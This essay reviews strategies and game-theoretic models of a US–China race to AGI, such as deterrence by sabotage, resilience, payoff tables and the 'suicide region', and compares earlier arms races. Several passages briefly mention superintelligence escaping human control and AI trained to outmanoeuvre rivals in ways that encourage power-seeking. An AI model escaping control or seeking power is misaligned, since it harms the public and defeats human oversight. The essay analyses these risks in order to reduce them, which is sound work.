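Which advice is better depends largely on how suddenly a decisive advantage would arrive, and leaders would have to choose without knowing that. If the advantage would come quickly, fortified data centres could help the leading country reach it safely, so a frightened rival might attack before the fortifications were finished. A rival has less to fear from waiting if the advantage would come slowly, and fortification then mainly removes an easy target.

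### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge slowly and unevenly, through many small steps, with scientific discoveries still needing validation and factories still needing time to make things. He therefore sees more danger in an accumulation of separate harms, such as terrorists designing a pathogen or AI systems escaping control, than in one country suddenly disarming another.

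He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against threats to both. Each would try to learn as much as it could about the other's AI and avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would protect their societies by improving cybersecurity, defending infrastructure and practising how to work through disruption. They would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

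Much of this would be worth doing even if Mazarr were wrong about the pace. The promise is the weak part, since a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably break it, and Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Avoiding a decisive disadvantage is at least a goal both countries can achieve, unlike having the largest possible lead. But if neither can measure the other's AI accurately, each may develop its own faster to be safe.

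RAND analyst Karl Mueller, who also worked on the original critique, and his colleague Frelinger propose a similar plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They draw on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, and the name recalls forces that could ride out a first strike and still hit back. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy is meant to prevent disaster whatever course the technology takes and to leave leaders as many options as possible, not to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

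It requires much less of China than MAIM does, because the United States could carry it out alone. It also offers some protection if China reaches AGI first. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related argument that resilience and risk management should be central to AI competition, because a country that falls behind at first could still do better over time.

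Beijing might find the Rideout strategy less comforting, because an American AI industry that nobody could disrupt, together with defences against Chinese AI weapons, could look like a protected bid for dominance even if the strategy was not meant as one. This would again create a security dilemma, though a milder one than a public threat of sabotage would. Resilience at home would also do little about a superintelligence that escaped from someone else's laboratory, which is half of the danger that led Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to propose MAIM.

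### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is a bad bet for a state, even judged by its own national interest. For much of the paper, they grant their opponents' assumption that AGI would bring decisive power. They think a race would raise the risk of AI escaping control, and also the risks of misuse, preventive war, social breakdown, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical safety research deals directly with only the first of these, and a race leaves less time for it. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

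They model the choice as a game between two countries, starting with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. They then lower the payoffs for racing when both countries race, because of the risks, and when only one does, because winning may not bring domination.

| What a country does | Payoff in the case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting domination |
|---|---|---|---|
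| Races while its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back, as does its rival | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races, as does its rival | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. In the last column, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races, so racing is never worse than holding back.

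The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. The authors warn that only the order of their numbers matters, but treating them as real quantities shows how strong this effect has to be. If a country's decision to race makes its rival 90 per cent likely to race, racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average. Holding back is worth more only if it brings the chance of the rival racing below 60 per cent.

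In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought this was realistic because the race had not really started. Governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Hegseth's memo has since made it harder to say that nobody in Washington is racing. The evidence that China puts spreading AI ahead of reaching AGI still supports their view, and it would be unfortunate to persuade Beijing to change that preference.

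They grant that MAIM could delay dangerous systems while researchers worked on safety, and that a race might carry as much risk of nuclear escalation as sabotage does. But they expect the delay to be temporary, and they worry that states under MAIM would train AI systems to outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking behaviour that safety researchers fear. They prefer international agreements on how to develop AGI safely, or on not building it yet, with ways to verify compliance and punish cheating.

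They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point for the punishment, but admit that there are few concrete proposals. Sanctions seem unlikely to stop a government that expects to dominate the world, or fears that someone else is about to. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations. An agreement not to race might therefore depend on a threat much like MAIM's. But the two sides would at least have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation, and inspectors as well as spies would be looking for violations.

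## Formal models of racing and restraint

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table in *Against racing to AGI* is a very small formal model. Game theorists describe a situation as a set of players, choices and payoffs, then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as when both countries in the table choose to race, and models help show which assumptions lead to such an outcome.

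### Cutting corners to win

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

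A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a working AI to the losing teams depends on the level of enmity between the teams. It is worth 0.5 to them at half enmity and 0 at full enmity, the same as a disaster.

If capability can be anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
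|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more rivals and more hatred between them make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, information can do so too. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, expect to gain little from a small cut in safety. Once they know every team's capability, the two best teams may find that they are almost level, and then a small cut can decide which of them wins.

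When all teams have full information, the leading team takes just enough risk to stop the second team from overtaking it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between the teams. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 can be completely safe.

This result supports the policy of keeping a large lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make its AI safe. But the teams cannot sabotage or attack one another, so a large lead carries no risk of war in the model. The leading team also knows exactly how far ahead it is, which no government does.

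Armstrong and colleagues point out that the results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax the assumption that the highest score always wins by letting luck play a part. They call a race more "decisive" when luck matters less. For example, a lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning when the decisiveness parameter is 1, and a 98 per cent chance when it is 20.

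Openness looks better when the model includes luck. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads decide the race. This matters for the dialogue that Trump and Xi set up. If the two governments compared their capabilities and found a gap of three years, both might relax, but a gap of three months could make them race harder. Whether a three-month lead would be decisive depends on how fast AI research is moving at the time.

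### Why a worse disaster might not deter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the risk of a worse disaster makes countries more careful with nuclear weapons but not in a race to AGI.

He begins with a state considering a nuclear first strike. V is the prize for disarming the rival, π the chance of doing so, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of acting. On average the strike is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting is worth 0, because the state survives and nothing changes. So striking first pays only if the prize is greater than

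V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a state with a 10 per cent chance of disarming its rival needs a prize above (10 + 900)/0.1 = 9,100 to justify attacking. At 90 per cent it needs only (10 + 100)/0.9, or about 122. Any technology that made submarines and mobile missiles easy to find would therefore be dangerous even if nobody had become more aggressive. More destructive retaliation has the opposite effect. If D rises to 10,000, the prize needed at a 10 per cent chance rises from 9,100 to 90,100.

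The formula also assumes assurance, since waiting is worth 0 only if the rival will leave the state alone. If the state expected to lose 500 by waiting, a prize above 4,100 would justify the strike at a 10 per cent chance of success.

In the AI version, π is the chance that an AGI turns out to be safe, and D is the damage to each country if it does not. The country that deploys first gets πV − (1 − π)D − I, as before. But the country that waits now gets −(1 − π)D, because its rival deploys instead and an uncontrolled AGI harms them both. The expected damage is the same whichever country deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first beats waiting whenever the prize is greater than

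V* = I/π

With I still at 10, the threshold is 100 if the AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being safe and about 11 if it has a 90 per cent chance. These thresholds no longer depend on D, so they would be the same if the disaster were a thousand times worse.

If the prize is 100 and the chance of safety is 90 per cent, deploying is worth 90 − 100 − 10 = −20, while letting the rival deploy is worth −100. Each country therefore tries to deploy first, although both would prefer that neither did, which is worth 0. Tan calls the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which here runs from 11 to 122. If D, the harm from a disaster, rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the range widens to 11 to 1,122, and neither country becomes more careful.

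### What Tan's result depends on

Most of the pressure to deploy comes from Tan's assumption that the loser gets nothing. If the loser receives a share S of the prize, the threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). In the example with a prize of 100, going first is worth 80 more than going second if the loser gets nothing and 35 more if the loser gets a quarter. If the loser gets 45 per cent, going first is worth slightly less than going second. At an equal split, there is no reason to pay the cost of going first.

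Tan defends the assumption by arguing that AGI would let the winner dominate its rival in every field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country one step behind would be dominated, and if they are right, the pressure is weaker. But the suicide region in this example disappears only when the loser gets about 48 per cent of the prize, more than any government is likely to promise a rival.

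Tan also assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance the rival would also hold back. For an AGI with a 10 per cent chance of being safe, the threshold rises from 100 to 1,000, because waiting now offers some chance of avoiding the disaster. The calculation includes D again, so a worse disaster once more makes countries more careful.

He makes this assumption because he is describing a race already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon at RAND, in which two countries choose whether to race before they have begun. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The disagreement is largely about whether the race has started, and official documents from Washington and Beijing differ on that question.

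The damage can also re-enter the calculation as a reason to race. Suppose a government puts the chance of safety at 90 per cent for its own AGI and 80 per cent for its rival's. With D at 1,000, it expects to lose 110 by deploying, even if the AGI is worth nothing to it, and 200 by letting the rival deploy. The worse it thinks the disaster would be, the more eager it is to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified building what they warn about. Both sides can reason this way at once, although they can't both be right that their own AGI is safer.

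Tan's remedies are meant to penalize only the racer. A developer might have to post collateral that it would lose if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. To produce the best outcome for both countries, the collateral would have to be twice the damage to each (2D), and Tan admits that nobody could post that much against global ruin. The sabotage threatened under MAIM would similarly penalize the country that raced.

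He expects inspections to calm a race early on, when they show that a rival is years away, and to provoke a sprint at the end, when they show that the rival is close. He is sceptical that a limited AI disaster would serve as a warning, because it would raise everyone's estimate of D, which does not affect the decision. This seems too confident, because a disaster that frightened both governments could also make each think the other more likely to hold back. In the example above, even a 10 per cent chance of the other side holding back made a large difference.

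### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a country's own interests. In its model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its superintelligence escapes control. A pausing country removes that risk but is more likely to lose. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Loss of control gives both countries a payoff of −C, which can be far worse than losing.

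For two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, a country that races against a pausing rival has an 82 per cent chance of winning. The paper's formulas then give these average payoffs:

| What a country does | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, as does its rival | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races while its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Races, as does its rival | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
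| Pauses while its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and end up worse off than if both had paused. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so no treaty is needed. When C is 5, each country wants to match the other, so both would pause if they trusted each other and race otherwise. The shifts between these three cases come at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9.

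If the winner's advantage falls by 30 per cent, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built has almost the same effect, because a country has less to gain from racing to build something that may be impossible.

A large lead can encourage the laggard to race. Suppose one country has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is 2. The leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent while the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The result agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a big lead makes the leader safer, but the laggard may win with a dangerous system. A government that wants a large lead for safety therefore has to consider how its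 rival will respond.

In the model, a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe and one of the two countries still wins the race to build it, so a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. This makes a moratorium look too attractive. A real one might last for decades without solving the safety problem, and governments would give up the benefits of superintelligence in the meantime.

The authors base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers, but it is still a judgement. If it were 5 per cent, evenly matched countries would need a C above 2.9, not 1.6, before a mutual pause was stable. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This affiliation may have affected which assumptions seemed natural, though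 it does not affect the algebra.

### Turning the racers' assumptions against them

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that countries face a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They borrow two premises from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that anyone who accepts both premises should oppose racing.

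An advantage is decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence and arrives too suddenly for rivals to keep up. China has a strong reason to attack any project that would produce such an advantage. The United States could avoid that danger if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but this contradicts the premise. It could also avoid the danger if China did not know about the project, which is unlikely for anything so large, or if China expected to win the race itself, which means that the United States might lose.

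The same premises make the other dangers worse. Sudden progress leaves the least time to learn how to control a system, and an AI that could overpower China's armed forces could presumably overpower America's. Even if the AI stayed under control, the people controlling it would have more power than American elections and courts could easily check.

This argument works well against someone who expects superintelligence to bring total dominance, but less well against the White House's claim about pre-eminence, which could rest on economic growth and better weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But the two policies may look the same to Beijing, since both involve buying as many advanced chips as possible.

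Their optimism about verification is less convincing. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. An AI company that does its automated research on the same kinds of chips it uses to serve customers fits neither description.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar case without a formal model. They argue that a country that races could lose, could provoke a war, or could lose control of what it builds. (Dung is also an author of the moratorium model and of *Against racing to AGI*, so the three papers are not independent of one another.)

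They acknowledge reasons to doubt the second danger. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence would also be less likely to worry about losing control, which adds to the dilemma Clark described.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether the leader in an AI race would use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped and as the best team does in Armstrong's model. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned with human aims. They add that much of the lobbying about a Chinese race to superintelligence comes from American technology companies, which benefit if the government believes China is racing.

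Their most practical suggestion is to share safety research with rivals, since no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. There is a Cold War precedent: the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In Armstrong's terms, shared research would let a team become safer without falling behind, so nobody would have to trust a promise to slow down. Sharing would not reassure a government that mainly fears its rival's AI will work as intended.

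### Showing a new capability or hiding it

In the models of racing, states either have information about each other or lack it, but real governments choose what to show. Revealing a new weapon too early gives a rival time to copy or counter it, and a state that waits too long gets no deterrent value from it. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have proposed that revealing a capability makes more sense the less unique it is and the harder it is to counter.

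American submarine tracking failed the second test, because revealing it could have led the Soviets to make their submarines quieter. In the 1960s the United States was very good at following Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret until a spy ring gave it away. According to War on the Rocks, the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability. Stealth aircraft were better suited to display, because the Soviets could learn that a stealth bomber existed, and worry about their air defences, without learning how to detect it. War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and the B-2 among the successful American uses of disclosure against the Soviet Union, and Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses both aircraft as case studies.

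Jensen and colleagues at CSIS (2024) use a formal model in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* to examine when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. One such case is when a much weaker rival is pushing because it has misjudged the balance of power. If the Philippines kept challenging Chinese ships in the South China Sea, for instance, China might test a new weapon instead of sending a larger fleet. This works only if the gap in power really is large and the rival notices and understands the display.

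A state might also reveal a weapon to an equally strong rival that is taking risks because it fears a loss. Jensen imagines China surrounding Taiwan with ships and aircraft during a period of economic decline and political intrigue in Beijing. Instead of sending more bombers and carriers, the United States could reveal a hidden technology to show Chinese leaders that their odds were worse than they thought.

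This is the least convincing part of the analysis, because a new American weapon could also persuade already desperate leaders that their position would only get worse. Jensen himself says the United States would need very good intelligence about the leaders involved.

Finally, a state can show off new weapons to make up for a poor performance elsewhere. Jensen expected Russia to do this because its army had done badly in Ukraine. By the same logic, a state has less reason to reveal its weapons when its rival looks weak. In September 2024, social media accounts probably linked to the Chinese Communist Party claimed that a Houthi missile fired at Israel had flown past several American destroyers. If others believed American defences were poor, China could keep its own new weapons hidden for longer.

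Much military AI is poorly suited to display under Green and Long's rule, for the reasons Lonergan gives. Displays can also affect the race itself. A display that made a rival think it was years behind might persuade it to compete less, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' work, or might make sabotage more attractive. A display that revealed only a small lead would show the rival that an all-out effort could succeed.

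### Numbers that nobody has

All these models need a value for the prize, which nobody knows. Tan places today's race inside the suicide region on a chart, but he estimates neither the value of AGI nor the damage from losing control of it. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures nuclear powers could take to protect their deterrents. If he is right, the winner's advantage is much smaller than Tan assumes.

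The chance of losing control is just as uncertain. Several of these papers use a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The respondents disagreed widely and were giving opinions about machines that did not exist.

Tan's assumption that safety improves with time spent on research has the same problem. In his formula, five years of work gives an AGI a 92 per cent chance of being safe if the learning rate is 0.5 a year, but only a 39 per cent chance if the rate is 0.1. Whether a short pause is worth having depends on this rate, which nobody has measured.

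The models also depend on what leaders believe, which may be far from the truth. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley Park declaration signed by 28 countries, and the safety institutes that followed. But the letters and polls show what researchers and voters think, and the institutes were founded before the second Trump administration. Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he thinks the winner's advantage is very large, and his reluctance to add guardrails suggests that he does not think C is very large. In the moratorium model, a leader with those beliefs races.

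Each leader must also guess what the other will do. In the moratorium model, if two countries are evenly matched and C is 5, a government does better by pausing if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that its rival will pause too. If C is 2, that chance must be at least 79 per cent. A leader who put C at 1 would race even if he were certain that the other side had stopped. Inspections and regular talks could give a government the confidence it needs to pause, so they would be most useful to leaders who were moderately worried about losing control.

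## What earlier technology races show

Earlier arms races show what states did when they led in a technology or feared falling behind, though they can't be used to estimate how much AGI would be worth. Four cases are especially relevant: the battleship race before 1914, the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the missile gap of the late 1950s, and the American bet on precision weapons in the 1970s and 1980s.

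It is hard to generalise from these four races. Historians mostly write about races that were close, frightening or followed by a war, and when a lead is so large that nobody challenges it, there is no race to write about. This probably biases the sample against the claim that leads deter. Three of the four races also involve the same two countries, so they are not really independent tests.

### Battleships before 1914

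In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a battle fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted this fleet to deter a British attack and to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal empire. He reasoned that if Germany had 60 battleships, the Royal Navy would need at least 90 to be sure of winning, and that Britain could neither afford nor crew that many.

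Tirpitz was wrong, as Seligmann (2016) explains in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*. Britain outbuilt Germany and also kept making its ships bigger, faster and better armed, so Germany had to keep up in quality as well as numbers. HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own. By August 1914 Britain had 45 battleships and battle cruisers of the new type in service or under construction, while Germany had 26, four fewer than the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio required.

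Britain overestimated how fast Germany would build battleships. In late 1908 the Admiralty learned that German yards had received contracts for new battleships months ahead of the published schedule. It had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. Now it feared Germany would have 17, or even 21. The British government had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908, but after a public panic it agreed to build eight more.

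Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the reports of early contracts were true, as Tirpitz admitted in March 1909, but neither of the two ships entered service early. British officers had seen Germany's excellent shipyards and gun factories, but knew much less about the slow deliveries of armour plate and the German navy's cumbersome purchasing system. An analyst who counted a rival's AI chips without asking whether it had the electricity to run them could make a similar mistake.

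The Admiralty does not seem to have invented the threat to get more money. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had strictly opposed defence spending, and he risked his career to demand the ships. One of the Admiralty's informants ran a company that made naval guns and stood to gain, and the Admiralty asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Governments that rely on technology companies for information about Chinese AI might want to seek independent confirmation too.

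Britain kept its lead in the naval race with Germany, but the two countries still went to war in 1914. The race did not cause the decision for war, according to 1914-1918-online, but it left both countries hostile and suspicious. Losing it also added to German elites' panic about their country's future as a world power, which helped produce the brinkmanship of July 1914. This is a problem for the claim that a technological lead deters war, because a lead that frightens the losing side can make it more willing to take risks.

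British naval superiority did deter the German battle fleet from seeking a full-scale battle. The fleet spent most of the war in port because its commanders expected to lose. But battleships could not stop an army from marching through Belgium, and German generals hoped to win on land before a naval blockade could hurt them. A lead in AI might similarly deter a cyberattack or a landing on Taiwan while doing little about a crisis that started elsewhere.

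Historians disagree about how much of Britain's naval building was a response to Germany. Some argue that France and Russia worried the Admiralty more, but Seligmann rejects this. 1914-1918-online takes a middle position, in which Germany became the main concern only after 1906. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* uses the race to warn that a weaker but determined rival can threaten a lead that its holder takes for granted. The warning is fair, since Britain stayed ahead only by raising taxes to pay for more ships. But it is about how to keep a lead, and Britain's experience suggests that keeping one is not enough to prevent a war.

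### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, a more complete lead than any country is likely to have in AI. Even so, the Soviet Union cut the remaining land routes to the Western sectors of Berlin on 24 June 1948. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade the following May.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The stockpile grew from 2 warheads in 1945 to 50 in 1948, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the crisis. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack, crews typically missed by almost two miles. Soviet spies probably gave Stalin a reasonable idea of all this.

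Stalin also thought he had a lot to lose by waiting. The Western powers were combining their zones of Germany into a new state, which Soviet officials expected to join a bloc against them. In the earlier worked example's terms, peace was no longer worth 0 to him. A blockade also meant that the Americans would have to be the ones to escalate, by shooting their way through or dropping an atomic bomb, and a threat to do either over access to a city would have been hard to believe.

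But the Soviet Union was very careful. It could have taken Berlin quickly, since it had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe outside its own borders and the West had about ten available there. Instead it left the air corridors open, did not jam the airlift's radar, and allowed food and coal from its own zone into the Western sectors. Soviet officers kept helping to manage the air traffic, although the airlift was defeating their blockade. Before the blockade, Stalin had also dropped a request to occupy part of Japan and withdrawn his troops from Iran when the Americans and others objected.

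The bomb may explain some of this restraint. Stalin privately called it a powerful thing while dismissing it in public, and Soviet generals worried about what 10 or 15 bombs could do to their cities. However, there is little direct evidence that he considered an American nuclear response when he planned the blockade. His country had just lost some 27 million people in a war, which was a good reason to avoid another even without atomic bombs. Historians have some of the Soviet side's private conversations, but the record would look much the same whether the bomb deterred Stalin or he simply did not want a war.

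The historian David Holloway concluded that the American nuclear monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force, but also less willing to compromise for fear of looking weak. The monopoly also made Stalin want his own bomb, which he told his scientists would "remove the great danger from us". They tested one four years after Hiroshima.

The United States did not use those four years to destroy the Soviet programme, although some Americans urged it to. This is mild evidence against Burdette and Demelash's fear that a state would attack to protect a monopoly on AGI. But the Americans had few bombs, poor maps and inaccurate bombers, and could not have been confident of success, so their restraint is a weaker guide to what a country with a better weapon would do.

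### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Late that year the CIA forecast that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force forecast 500. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Throughout the scare, the United States had at least as many in service as the Soviet Union.

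The error arose partly because politicians took analysts' estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could build as forecasts of how many they would build. The US Air Force, which wanted missiles of its own, gave the highest figures, and John F. Kennedy preferred them when he ran for president in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number did not matter as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. In a 1968 draft talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA accepted that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it.

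Kennedy committed money before the intelligence agencies had settled whether the Soviets were ahead in missiles. In his first weeks in office he sped up the Polaris missile submarine programme by nine to ten months (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961). Shortly afterwards his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, caused an uproar by telling reporters that the Soviets probably had no more intercontinental missiles than the United States (Time, *Defense*). In March Kennedy still asked Congress for ten more Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and 150 more land-based Minuteman missiles, Time reported.

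American intelligence agencies did not cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers until September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. The American build-up continued, eventually reaching 41 missile submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

This money was not entirely wasted. Polaris submarines were hard to find at sea, which gave the United States less reason to fire first in a crisis, so a president might have wanted them whatever the Soviets were building. McNamara could also point out that the Soviets might catch up later, and the September estimate forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. But a government that buys the right weapon because of a false alarm is lucky, and the next false alarm may lead it to buy the wrong one.

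In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was far ahead, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. A year later he was putting missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba's government, but many historians think he also wanted a cheap way to narrow the gap. That is plausible, because the September estimate put his launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300. Those missiles could reach Europe from the Soviet Union, but they could reach the United States only from somewhere as close as Cuba. If these historians are right, Khrushchev took the risk partly because he knew the Americans had discovered their lead.

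### Precision weapons and the Soviet general staff

Of the four cases, the American investment in precision weapons, known as the second offset, is the most favourable to the deterrence claim. NATO faced roughly three times as many tanks as it had. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency began Assault Breaker, a project to find armoured columns far behind the front using airborne radar and destroy them with missiles that released smaller guided weapons. In a 1982 test, five of the smaller weapons hit five stationary tanks.

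Soviet officers took this seriously. In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear weapons in effect. Assault Breaker never entered service, and its main successors arrived only around 1990. Soviet planners were worrying about weapons that NATO did not yet have, so a technological lead can influence an opponent before it is of much use in a war.

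It is less clear whether this changed any Soviet decision. Admirers of the offset argue that it convinced Soviet leaders they could neither win a conventional war in Europe nor afford to keep competing. Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks. But the Politburo had dismissed Ogarkov in September 1984, a few months after his warning, so its members had not simply accepted his advice. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put most weight on economic decline, which made the rivalry with the West too expensive. Robert English gives more credit to new ideas among Gorbachev's advisers. Guided weapons could have added to the economic pressure, but their effect is hard to separate from the effects of the war in Afghanistan, nuclear forces and a badly run economy.

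Soviet leaders may also never have intended to start a war, in which case precision weapons could not have deterred them. The Warsaw Pact war plans that have come to light describe a fast advance into Western Europe, but usually in response to a NATO attack. How well precision weapons worked became clear only in the Gulf War of 1991, when the Warsaw Pact was already breaking up.

### Who gains from a new technology

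Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely through its economy gains the most economic power, often decades after their invention. He thinks this matters more than inventing and dominating a few new industries, such as cotton in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the nineteenth, and collecting large early profits from them, which is the common explanation for a country's rise.

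Ding tests these explanations against three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's rise to the gradual spread of machinery through many trades, helped by a large supply of practical mechanics. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes the American rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gunmakers to the makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to use these techniques.

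The third case is Japan, whose companies by the 1980s were beating American ones in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* how much this frightened the American policy establishment. Japan never overtook the United States, and Ding's explanation is that American businesses adopted computers more widely, partly because American universities trained more software engineers. In his statistical analysis of 19 economies between 1995 and 2020, countries that were better at training software engineers also tended to adopt computers faster.

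Japan is the best test of the theory because, on the older view, its dominance of new industries should have put it ahead, and it did not. But Japan's property and stock bubble burst around 1990, and its working-age population began to shrink soon afterwards. Either would have slowed its rise, however well its companies used computers. With only three technological revolutions in 250 years to study, it is also easy to choose an explanation that fits.

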